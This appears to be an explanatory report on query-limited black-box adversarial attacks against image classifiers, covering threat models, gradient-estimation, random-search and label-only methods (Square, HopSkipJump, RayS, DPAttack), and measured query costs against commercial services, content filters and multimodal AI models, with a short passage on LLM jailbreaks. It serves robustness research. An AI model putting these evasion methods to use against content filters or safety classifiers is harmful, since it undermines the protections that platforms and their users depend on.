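# Query-limited black-box attackers and the robustness of machine learning models

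## What a query-limited attacker can see and do

A query-limited black-box attacker tries to make a machine learning model err. The attacker cannot look inside the model, but can send it a limited number of inputs and read the replies. Most research on such attackers concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a score for every label and picking the label with the highest score. The attacker usually wants an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model mislabels it.

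### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. The same change could also make another network trained on different images misclassify it.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a much simpler model. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the digit by whether the total is above a threshold. The researchers changed every pixel's value by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), raising or lowering it according to the sign of its weight. This increased the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people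 can still read such digits easily.

This happens because small changes to many pixels add up. If an image has n pixels and the weights have average size m, changing every pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the total by εmn. These digit images have 784 pixels, so the total moved by 196 times the average weight while no pixel moved by more than a quarter of its range. Photographs have far more pixels and need far smaller changes. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier, gave a photograph with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

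Random changes of the same size have very little effect, because they push the total up about as often as down. An attacker therefore has to know which direction is harmful. This can be calculated from the model's weights, but an attacker who doesn't have them has to learn it by querying the model.

The perturbation limit ε is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel, ℓ2 measures Euclidean distance, and ℓ0 counts the changed pixels. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such limits match real threats poorly. A malware author can change a program by any amount, as long as it still does its damage. They defend the limits as precise enough to test, and argue that a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail against a less restricted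 attacker too.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it must make the model output one particular wrong label.

### Levels of access

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the gradient, which shows how the model's scores would respond to a small change in every pixel at once. All other attackers are black-box attackers, though they differ considerably. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorted 164 published attacks by what the target model returns.

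The most informative reply is a score for every label. Attackers who get these scores commonly track the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses the standard criterion that an attack succeeds once the margin is negative. Scores help the attacker because the margin changes long before the label does. If a change to the input lowers the model's confidence in the correct label from 90% to 88%, the label stays the same, but the attacker learns that the change helped.

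Commercial services more often return scores for only the top few labels. Google's Cloud Vision uses tens of thousands of labels, and few customers would want a score for each. Suya and colleagues found just one published attack designed for such replies. They built a stronger one and allowed it 100,000 queries, but a label-only attack beat it most of the time. An attacker who receives scores can always ignore them, so this result reflects how little researchers had worked on attacks that use the top few scores, and doesn't show that those scores are worthless.

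With label-only access (many papers write "hard-label" or "decision-based"), the attacker sees only the winning label, as with a face-recognition tool that reports match or no match. The attacker in *GuidedRay* (2026) has no weights, gradients, confidences or training data, but does have at least one image that the model already assigns to the target class, as attackers at this level usually do. Nearly every small change to an ordinary photograph returns the same label, so the replies are informative only near the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. *GuidedRay* and related attacks start from an image on the other side of that boundary and work back towards the original.

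The most limited attacker cannot query the target at all before the real attempt. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author whose program must pass a scanner that only the victim can run. This attacker has to rely on a transfer attack, which means preparing the adversarial example on a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker holds, and hoping that it works on the target.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, complained that researchers use "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" for slightly different things. Readers of a black-box robustness claim therefore need to check which replies the attacker got. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the best score-based attacks can need only dozens of queries where label-only attacks need thousands.

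### Query budgets and adaptive querying

The query budget, often written Q, is the maximum number of queries an attacker may make to the target. If the budget runs out before the attacker finds an adversarial example, the attack has failed on that input. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack succeeds within budget, so it can't be interpreted without knowing the budget. Budgets exist because services charge fees and limit query rates, and because a burst of unusual queries draws attention. *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (Suya, Tian, Evans and Papotti, 2017) explicitly aims to minimize queries because each one carries some cost or risk of detection. Some black-box attackers face no budget, such as someone who owns a device with a model locked inside its secure hardware and can query it without limit.

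An attacker can learn more from the same number of queries by using earlier replies to choose each new query. Suppose 1,023 evenly spaced blends lie between an image labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog", and the label flips only once along the way. An attacker who starts with the middle blend and halves the remaining interval after each reply can locate the flip in ten queries, whereas one who must choose every query in advance has to submit all 1,023 blends to be sure of locating it. Definitions such as the one in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) therefore allow adaptive queries up to the budget Q.

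In this field, an attack is also called "adaptive" if it was designed with knowledge of the defence in place. Many published evaluations have used attacks that query adaptively but were designed without that knowledge.

### Existence, findability and cost

Discussions of robustness conflate whether an adversarial example exists, whether an attacker with q queries can find one, and how much effort finding one takes.

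Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, give definitions that keep existence and findability apart. Let X be an input drawn at random from the data and h(X) its true label. The adversarial risk of a classifier f is

AR(f, ε) = P[ some change γ with ‖γ‖ ≤ ε gives f(X + γ) ≠ h(X) ].

This is a fact about the model, whoever may be attacking it. Now let an attacker ask at most q queries and then commit to a rule p that moves each input by at most ε. The error this attacker causes is

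AR(f, p) = P[ f(p(X)) ≠ h(X) ],

which depends on the attacker as much as on the model.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) observed that theorists had long concentrated on whether adversarial examples exist, and proposed counting an attacker's queries instead. Recent work on convolutional networks, the standard architecture for images, shows that these are separate questions. One proof established that adversarial examples exist in such networks when their weights are random, but gave no way to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) then proved, under some conditions on the architecture, that a single gradient step reaches one, at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d for an input x with d dimensions. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 1/√d is about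 a quarter of one percent. But a gradient step requires the weights, and the theorem does not establish how many queries an attacker without them would need.

Cost is different again, because queries do not all have the same price. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, consider systems that filter out bad content. There a flagged query, one that the classifier labels as bad, may get the attacker's account suspended. They write

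cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the small price of any query and c_flagged the much larger extra price of a flagged one. On a standard image classifier, a label-only attack called RayS needed a median of 328 queries, of which 244 landed in the class that the attacker wanted to escape. If being flagged costs a thousand times as much as an ordinary query, those 244 account for more than 99.8% of the bill. A redesigned attack can then be cheaper while making more queries in total, and Debenedetti and colleagues built several like that. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, note that most existing methods still treat every query as equally expensive.

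### Why a low black-box error proves little

The definitions yield an inequality that everything later depends on. Suppose the attacker's rule p succeeds on some input x, so that f(p(x)) ≠ h(x). The rule moved x by at most ε, so the change it made is one of the changes whose existence AR(f, ε) counts. This holds for every input on which the attacker wins. Therefore

AR(f, p) ≤ AR(f, ε), for every attacker and every q.

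A white-box attacker with unlimited computing power attains the right-hand side by searching all the permitted changes. Even with ordinary computing power, an attacker who has the weights can run any black-box attack on their own copy of the model, so the best white-box attacker is never worse than the best black-box one.

The error under a q-query attacker is a lower bound on the white-box error, but not an upper bound. If an attacker with 1,000 queries succeeds on 2% of images, the white-box error could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. As an artificial example of a wide gap, suppose a classifier is always right, except that for each image one secret pattern, picked at random from 2¹⁰⁰ permitted patterns, makes it fail. Every image then has an adversarial example, which a white-box attacker can find by reading the code. With a million queries for an image, a label-only attacker has less than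 a one in 10²⁴ chance of finding it. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box robustness implies robustness to black-box attackers, "but not the other way around".

Researchers usually can't compute AR(f, ε) exactly, so they run particular attacks, which may be too weak to reveal the full risk. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between the true adversarial risk and the risk measured with one attacker the model's "obscurity" to that attacker. They re-tested published defences with attacks that don't use gradients. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0% for a denoising defence and from 75% to under 10% for another. Adversarial training, in which the model is trained on adversarial examples, showed no comparable drop from its 47% accuracy.

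*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) shows the same thing. One ballot-reading model has a measured robustness of 1.000 against a transfer attack and 0.498 against RayS. Both tests use the same norm and ε, and only the attacker differs.

A black-box attack sometimes beats a white-box algorithm. This happens under gradient masking, when adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not help find them. A white-box attacker is still at least as strong as a black-box one, because it can also run the black-box attack. Evaluators treat such a result as a warning sign. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) bases a test on it. Gradient-based attacks should outperform a black-box attack, and if they do not, the gradients are probably masked.

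### Hosted models and three restricted settings

Although white-box robustness is the stronger property, the query-limited attacker is worth studying because many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access to the outputs.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines three restricted settings based on services of this sort. In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees the probabilities but can make only a limited number of queries. The paper's example is Clarifai's detector of indecent images, which at the time cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so a million queries cost about $2,400. In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the top k labels, as with Google Cloud Vision. In the label-only setting, the attacker sees a label or a ranked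 list of labels without scores, as in photo-tagging apps.

They tested an attack for each setting on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attacks were targeted, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. In the two settings that gave the attacker less information, it saw only the top label, with its score in one and without it in the other.

| Setting | Content of a reply | Success rate | Median queries |
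|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Partial-information | top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label-only | top label | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding the scores multiplied the median query count by more than 200 and lowered the success rate by about nine percentage points. At Clarifai's price, the median attack would have cost about $6,500 instead of about $22. A measured query count, such as the 2.7 million here, shows only what one known attack needed. The query complexity, which is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can succeed, may be far lower. RayS, for example, needed 328 queries, also with label-only access. That attack was untargeted and ran against a different network, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but part of the difference comes from better attacks.

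It is also questionable whether a defence should rely on keeping weights secret. Carlini and colleagues accept secrets in a defence if the defender can easily replace them after a leak and if queries cannot extract them. Weights do badly on both counts, because replacing them means training again and every reply reveals a little about them. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) objects, however, that researchers grant attackers far too much. It examines a published attack on a hospital system that looks for improper access to patient records, in which a doctor or nurse has white-box access to the detector. It argues that a hospital where that is possible has a larger security problem than adversarial examples.

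Most of this vocabulary also applies to language models. A query is a prompt, and the scores are the probabilities of possible next words. The attacker often wants a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. There is usually no perturbation limit, because a jailbreak need not resemble any particular original prompt.

For both kinds of model, defenders can add noise to replies, round or withhold scores, watch for suspicious series of queries and cap how many queries a customer may send. All of these can make an attack take more effort without removing a single adversarial example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a model is no more robust when an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Eykholt and colleagues answer that security in practice consists largely of slowing attackers down and detecting them. The question throughout this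 report is whether, and in what sense, a model is robust if attacking it takes a lot of effort.

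## How attacks find adversarial examples from queries alone

Attackers without the model's weights can use its replies to learn how to change an input so that the model misclassifies it. Some attacks estimate the gradient from differences between scores. Others try random changes and keep the ones that help. Attackers who see only labels look for the decision boundary and then move along it.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

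Suppose the replies contain scores, and let f(x) be the margin of the correct label, which the attacker wants to push below zero. The obvious way to estimate the gradient of f is to take each colour value of each pixel in turn, raise and lower it by a small amount μ, and divide the resulting difference in f by 2μ. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 such values, or coordinates. Each needs two queries, so estimating one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and an attack takes many steps.

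It is much cheaper to change all the coordinates at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, in which every coordinate is an independent standard normal number, and computes

g = [f(x + μu) − f(x)] u / μ.

For small μ, the difference in brackets is about μ(∇f·u), so g is about (∇f·u)u. If u points along the gradient, g does too, and this holds even if u points against the gradient, because the bracket is then negative and reverses u. The parts of u perpendicular to the gradient are equally likely to point either way, so they cancel out over many draws, and the average of g tends to ∇f. Averaging over n directions takes n + 1 queries. A two-sided version compares f(x + μu) with f(x − μu) and takes 2n queries, but it removes the error from the curvature of f. Both versions are still in use, for example in the attacks that Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built in *Score-based Black-box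 Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*.

The attacker then takes a step of size η:

x ← Π(x − η·sign(g)).

The projection Π pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. The attacker draws new directions at the new point and repeats. With Q queries in total and N queries per estimate, the attacker can take Q/N steps.

With a hundred queries, enough for 50 two-sided directions, g is almost entirely noise, but a rough calculation shows why it is still useful. If the gradient has the same size m in every coordinate, the sign of g is right for about 50.7% of the coordinates, compared with 50% for guessing. As in the attack on handwritten digits, small changes to many pixels add up, and over 150,528 coordinates that small surplus lowers f by about 2,190mη in one step. If the attacker instead uses the hundred queries on 50 separate coordinates,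 all 50 signs are right, but changing those coordinates lowers f by only 50mη.

An attacker doesn't need the whole gradient either. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments reached success rates above 70% with the correct signs for only the largest 20–30% of gradient components. Ilyas and colleagues used the two-sided estimator and reported needing two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than coordinate-by-coordinate methods. Their median targeted attack took 11,550 queries, less than a twenty-fifth of the number needed to estimate one gradient coordinate by coordinate for a 224 by 224 image.

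The noise in g grows with the number of coordinates, so the attacker can save more queries by searching a smaller space. Neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients, so the attacker can reasonably change them together. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, only 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 unknowns remain, and even the coordinate-by-coordinate method needs just 4,704 queries per gradient. But this attacker can find only perturbations made of such blocks. Liu and colleagues measured how long the gradient keeps the same sign from pixel to pixel. Among the largest 2% of gradient components in convolutional networks, the sign changed at nearly every pixel, so large blocks lose some of the most useful information.

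The gradient changes little between neighbouring steps, so an attack called Bandits carries its estimate over from one step to the next and corrects it. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient's coordinates, flipping them in large blocks first and smaller ones later. All these methods depend on small differences between scores, so a little noise in the model's replies can disrupt them.

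### Random search

Random search does without a gradient estimate. The attacker proposes a change, looks at the score, and keeps the change if the score improved.

The simplest version is SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019). The attacker picks a direction q at random from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions and adds a small step αq to the image. If the probability of the correct label falls, the attacker keeps the step. Otherwise the attacker tries −αq, and if that doesn't lower it either, drops q and picks another direction. This took 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update on average. Because the directions are perpendicular, T accepted steps produce a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of exactly α√T. With the paper's step size of 0.2, for example, 625 accepted steps give a norm of 5.

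The number of queries depends heavily on the set of directions. Guo and colleagues first used single pixel values, and then smooth, low-frequency wave patterns. On a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, a step one way or the other lowered the correct label's probability for 98% of the wave patterns but only 73% of the pixel values. The median untargeted attack on ImageNet took 582 queries with waves and 944 with pixels. In targeted attacks the medians were 4,854 and 7,038, but after 60,000 queries the wave version had still failed on about 2.5% of images, while the pixel version had succeeded on all of them. The wave patterns span a smaller space, which is faster to search but may not contain an adversarial example for some images.

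In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) pointed out that SimBA takes small steps and can't undo a bad one. Their attack uses the whole perturbation limit from the start. Successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually change nearly every coordinate by the full +ε or −ε, so the attack considers only perturbations of that kind. It starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, with random signs. At each step the attacker picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation of each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the result if the margin falls. The squares begin at 5% of the image's area, about 50 pixels on a side for a 224 by 224 image, and shrink on a fixed schedule.

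Square changes work well against convolutional networks, which begin by multiplying small square patches of the image by learned filters. A square covers more whole patches than any other shape of the same area. In a test on a ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, the attack took 73 queries on average when it changed squares with one sign per colour, and 401 when it changed the same number of randomly scattered pixels with independent signs. On VGG-16, the median was one query, so for at least half of the images the opening stripes were enough and the attacker used no feedback from the model.

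Gradient masking does not stop random search, because random search never uses gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an adversarially trained model for handwritten digits under an ℓ2 limit of 2. A standard white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts reduced the model's accuracy to 59.8%, while Square, a random search attack, reduced it to 16.7% with 10,000 queries.

### Attacks that see only labels

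An attacker who sees only labels can approximate a score. Ilyas and colleagues sent many noisy copies of each image and used the share that kept the target label as the score. Estimating each value of f this way takes a batch of queries, and each gradient estimate needs many values. This helps explain why their attack used a median of 2.7 million queries.

Most later attacks follow the geometry of the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker starts from an image that the model already labels differently from the original, such as random noise or, in a targeted attack, a photograph of the target class. The attacker then takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same, followed by a small step towards the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new image and continues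 from there. The attacker judges the step length by the share of sideways steps that keep the wrong label. A share of around 50% means that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, and a much lower share means that the steps are too long.

Given enough queries, this random walk finds very small perturbations. On a ResNet-50, its median perturbation was smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack and slightly larger than that of DeepFool, both leading white-box attacks. Hiding the model's scores and gradients made the search longer but did not make the perturbations much larger.

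Later attacks measure distances to the boundary instead of walking blindly. Most of them search for the direction in which the boundary is nearest, as Debenedetti and colleagues explain. Bisection, the repeated halving described earlier, finds the distance in any one direction with about ten queries. An attack called OPT makes many small random changes to the current direction, bisects again for each one, and combines the differences in distance into a gradient estimate like the one above.

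HopSkipJump, one of the most widely used label-only attacks, avoids most of that bisection. Each iteration has three stages:

1. The attacker bisects between the original and a wrongly labelled image to find a point on the boundary.
2. The attacker adds n small random vectors r₁, …, rₙ to that point, one per query, and sets zᵢ = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The average of zᵢrᵢ approximates the direction that leads most directly into the wrongly labelled region.
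3. The attacker takes a large step in that direction, halves it until the label is wrong, and bisects back towards the original.

The average in stage 2 is the random-direction estimator with the score difference reduced to a single bit. Each measurement is less informative than OPT's but takes about a tenth as many queries. Debenedetti and colleagues found that HopSkipJump needed less than a fifth of OPT's queries to achieve the same result.

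RayS is an attack for the ℓ∞ norm that does not estimate a gradient. Like Square, it considers only directions in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. The attacker flips the signs in one block of the image and checks whether the label is still wrong at the current best distance. If not, the attacker discards the flip after that one query. If so, the new direction is better, and the attacker bisects to find the shorter distance at which the label becomes wrong. The blocks get smaller as the attack proceeds.

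That bisection took up about 64% of RayS's queries. *ADBA* (2024) avoids much of it by comparing two candidate flips at the same trial distance. If only one of them still gives the wrong label, the attack keeps that one without measuring its exact boundary distance. One version sets the trial distance at the median of the distribution of boundary distances, which is an efficient way to tell two candidates apart.

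Liu and colleagues' DPAttack improves on the starting direction of RayS. RayS first changes all coordinates in the same direction, which on a ResNet-50 reached the boundary at a median distance of 0.533, about half of the full pixel range. DPAttack starts with noise that has the same mix of frequencies as the image, which the attacker can compute without any queries. This reduced the median distance to 0.069. DPAttack then flips the signs of whole patches already present in the noise, so it works with between 6,000 and 20,000 units instead of about 150,000 coordinates.

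If flagged queries are much worse for the attacker than others, bisection is a poor choice, because about half of its queries are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced it with a walk that starts on the unflagged side and stops at the first flag. Locating the boundary to one part in a thousand can take up to 1,000 queries this way, but only one is flagged. Taking coarse steps first and then fine ones reduces the total to at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged. With such a walk, RayS needed less than half as many flagged queries but two to three times as many ordinary ones. The equivalent change to HopSkipJump multiplied the ordinary queries by 350 to 1,400. Salmani and colleagues object that this approach ignores the burden of ordinary queries, since the modified HopSkipJump makes about ten million queries for every 1,000 that are flagged.

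### Measured costs on open models

The table gives results for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Debenedetti and colleagues counted the queries needed for the median perturbation to shrink to the size limit. The other two papers set a query limit (10,000 for Andriushchenko and colleagues, 5,000 for Liu and colleagues) and took the median and mean over successful attacks only.

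| Attack | Replies | Limit | Median queries | Mean queries | Success rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | label | ℓ2, 10 | 9,731 | – | – | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| Boundary | label | ℓ2, 10 | 4,555 | – | – | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| Sign-OPT | label | ℓ2, 10 | 2,873 | – | – | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | label | ℓ2, 10 | 1,752 | – | – | Debenedetti and colleagues |
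| HopSkipJump | label | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 3,591 | – | – | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| RayS | label | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 328 | – | – | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| Bandits | scores | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 136 | 727 | 98.6% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| SignHunter | scores | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 39 | 129 | 99.9% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Square | scores | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 11 | 73 | 100% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
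| HopSkipJump | label | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 149 | 210 | 21% | Liu and colleagues |
| RayS | label | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 263 | 522 | 100% | Liu and colleagues |
| ADBA | label | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 102 | 249 | 100% | Liu and colleagues |
| DPAttack | label | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 39 | 180 | 100% | Liu and colleagues |

Debenedetti and colleagues say that the original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. Comparing that with RayS's 328 queries exaggerates the progress, because Boundary needed 4,555 in their own test. The two Boundary figures differ partly because the test measured queries to get half the images within a fixed distance, which is much easier than finding small perturbations reliably. In the same test and norm, HopSkipJump improved on Boundary by a factor of 2.6. RayS improved on HopSkipJump by a factor of 11 in the ℓ∞ norm, where restricting the search to ±1 directions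 helps.

By 2026, label-only attacks on an undefended network needed almost as few queries as score-based ones. DPAttack's median is dozens of queries, whereas *Random Logit Scaling* gives thousands for label-only attacks. DPAttack's mean is about two and a half times that of Square, a score-based attack, at the same ε, though the two were tested on different samples of images. These results are for untargeted attacks with an ℓ∞ limit, the easiest kind, and don't carry over to targeted attacks.

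DPAttack needs more queries against other models. Liu and colleagues also tested it on a large CLIP model, which classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions, using photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. With ε = 0.05 and up to 40,000 queries per image, it succeeded on every image, with a median of 103 queries and a mean of 1,555. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, it succeeded on only about half the images within 1,000 queries, compared with 97.5% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

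Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 29 query-based attacks under one protocol in *BlackboxBench*. Square was the best random-search attack using scores, and RayS was the best using only labels. The only attacks that did better overall also used a surrogate model. For most attacks, two newer architectures, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, took more queries per unit of success than ResNet-50. The extra queries did not reflect white-box robustness, since none of these architectures resisted attackers who had the weights.

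Some new attacks don't fit this comparison. The November 2026 attack by Chen and colleagues uses an image generator to alter a picture while keeping it natural-looking, and sets no limit on how much the pixels may change. With 720 queries per image, it reduced the average accuracy of eleven models to 12.1%.

### Failures and hard inputs

HopSkipJump's median of 149 queries in the table is lower than RayS's 263, but it covers only the 21% of images on which the attack succeeded. An attack that succeeds only on the easiest images will have a low median. If failures counted as more than 5,000 queries each, HopSkipJump's median would be more than 5,000. The attack did much better in tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, where it got the median perturbation below a tighter limit with 3,591 queries. They used some improved settings from other researchers, and the difference in settings is the most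 likely reason for the gap.

Mean query counts can mislead in the same way. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square with the low-frequency version of SimBA on a network called Inception v3, with an ℓ2 limit of 5. On the images that Square, SimBA and Bandits could all break, Square averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. Over all the images each attack broke, however, Square averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA 651. Square's mean was higher because it failed on only 7.1% of the images, compared with 35.5% for SimBA, and the additional images it broke took many queries.

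Even without any failures, a median says little about the upper half of the distribution. The CLIP model shows how long that half can be:

| Query limit per image | DPAttack's success rate on CLIP |
|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 78.5% |
| 3,000 | 88.5% |
| 15,000 | 98% |
| 40,000 | 100% |

Capping queries at 100 per image would stop this attack on half of the images. The cap would barely hinder an attacker who needs any one image to get through, but an attacker who needs a particular image might need hundreds of times the median number of queries.

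Zheng and colleagues investigated why some images defeated every attack in their benchmark or took a very large number of queries. Plots of the regions around these images showed that they lay far from the decision boundary, while easy images lay close to it, often with several other classes nearby. Distance from the boundary makes an image more robust, but the boundary was not always beyond the perturbation limit. A white-box attack that followed the true gradient still found adversarial examples for some of the images on which gradient estimation failed or used far more queries.

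## What attacks on commercial image services have cost

Most of the query counts so far come from networks that researchers could download and run. Commercial services are harder to attack in some ways, because the attacker doesn't know the full list of labels, sees only some of the scores and pays for every query. Even so, the price of changing a service's answer has fallen from several dollars per image to a few cents.

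### Direct attacks on live services

Ilyas and colleagues carried out the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, which labels the contents of images. The service returned up to ten labels with confidence scores that were not probabilities. They wanted it to label a photograph of skiers "dog". They started from a photograph of a dog and changed it in small steps to resemble the photograph of the skiers, using the score for "dog" to keep that label in the list. The final image looked like the skiers but still got the label "dog". They showed this for one image, with a perturbation limit of ε = 0.1, twice the limit in their laboratory tests, and gave no query count.

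Guo and colleagues tested SimBA, their random-search attack, on the same service in 2019. Since Google returned only the top labels, they aimed to remove the original top three from the list, and tracked the highest score among those three. In one case, labels for camera equipment were replaced by "gun" and "weapon". Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries. They compared SimBA with only one other attack, which was label-only, because others might have cost up to $150 per image. Within 5,000 queries, SimBA succeeded on about 70% of images and the label-only attack on 25%.

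*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) had the same goal and reached a higher success rate with far fewer queries. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an attack on two models that Clarifai sold for filtering sexual and other unwanted images. The attack took about a minute per image. In the most recent test, in 2026, Liu and colleagues ran their label-only DPAttack against four services, using random ImageNet photographs and ε = 0.05.

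| Test | Service | Reply used | Images | Queries per image | Price per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Practical Black-box Attacks* | Clarifai | scores | chosen by the researchers | about 200 | $0.48 | 95.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | Google | top labels, scores | 50 | up to 5,000 | up to $7.50 | about 70% |
| *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* | Google | top labels, scores | 50 | 314 (mean) | $0.47 | 84% |
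| Liu and colleagues | Google | top label | – | 19 (mean) | $0.03 | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | Imagga | top label | – | 20 (mean) | – | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | Baidu | top label | – | 20 (mean) | – | 90% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tencent | top label | – | 20 (mean) | – | 75% |

The prices apply Google's 2019 rate and Clarifai's 2018 rate of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, and the means cover successful attacks only.

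The fall from 314 queries to 19 on Google's service exaggerates the progress, because the later attack only had to change the top label, which is easier than removing three labels. Google's top two labels for the camera picture were "Camera Accessory" and "Product", so an attack could have changed the top label by swapping them, without making the service wrong. A fairer comparison is between DPAttack and ADBA, an older label-only attack that Liu and colleagues ran on the same four services. With ε = 0.1, DPAttack succeeded on at least 97% of images at every service, while ADBA succeeded on 53% at Google and 33% at Tencent.

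Attackers who also have surrogate models can succeed with even fewer queries. With 20 surrogates, *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) changed Google's top label for 91% of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries per image. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports 92% success on 50 images against Baidu's service, but it started from changes computed on a surrogate, and many images fooled the service before the queries had finished.

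General-purpose AI models that accept images are newer targets. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that an attack making 121 queries per image costs about 15 cents per image with GPT-5 and 21 cents with either Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is $1.27 to $1.76 per 1,000 queries, close to what Google charged for image labels in 2019. An older query-based attack, AttackVLM, succeeded on at most 2% of images with up to 241 queries. This low success rate doesn't show that the models are robust, since a better attack might succeed with the same number of queries.

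Query counts also determine how long an attack takes. According to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Microsoft's Azure Face service accepts 20 requests a minute from free users and, by default, 10 a second from paying users. At the paid rate, a 20-query attack would take two seconds, and Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack, which used 2.7 million queries, would take about three days. At the free rate, the same attacks would take one minute and about three months.

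### The price of a flagged query

The fees above are the same for every query. For websites that filter uploads, Debenedetti and colleagues use a cost formula in which every query has an ordinary price, c₀, and each flagged query adds a much larger one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. This is an educated guess, since platforms reveal little about their filters.

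Attacks designed to save queries do badly on this measure because their queries are often flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues tested attacks on ImageNet, treating the original label as the flagged one, and at least half of every attack's queries were flagged. The share was 50% to 54% for HopSkipJump, 74% for RayS and 84% for the Boundary Attack. A yes-or-no query yields the most information, one bit, when both answers are equally likely. Query-saving attacks therefore send many queries that have about a 50% chance of being flagged, which gives the attacker only two bits per flagged query.

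The same choice between bisection and a one-way walk arises in the egg-drop puzzle. An egg breaks only if it falls from above some unknown floor of a 100-floor building, and the solver must work out how many drops it takes to find that floor.

- With plenty of eggs, halving the range each time takes about 7 drops and breaks 3 or 4 eggs on average.
- With two eggs, one can drop the first from every tenth floor until it breaks, then try the floors in between with the second. This takes at most 19 drops, and about 11 on average.
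- With one egg, one has to go up a floor at a time, which takes about 50 drops on average and up to 100.

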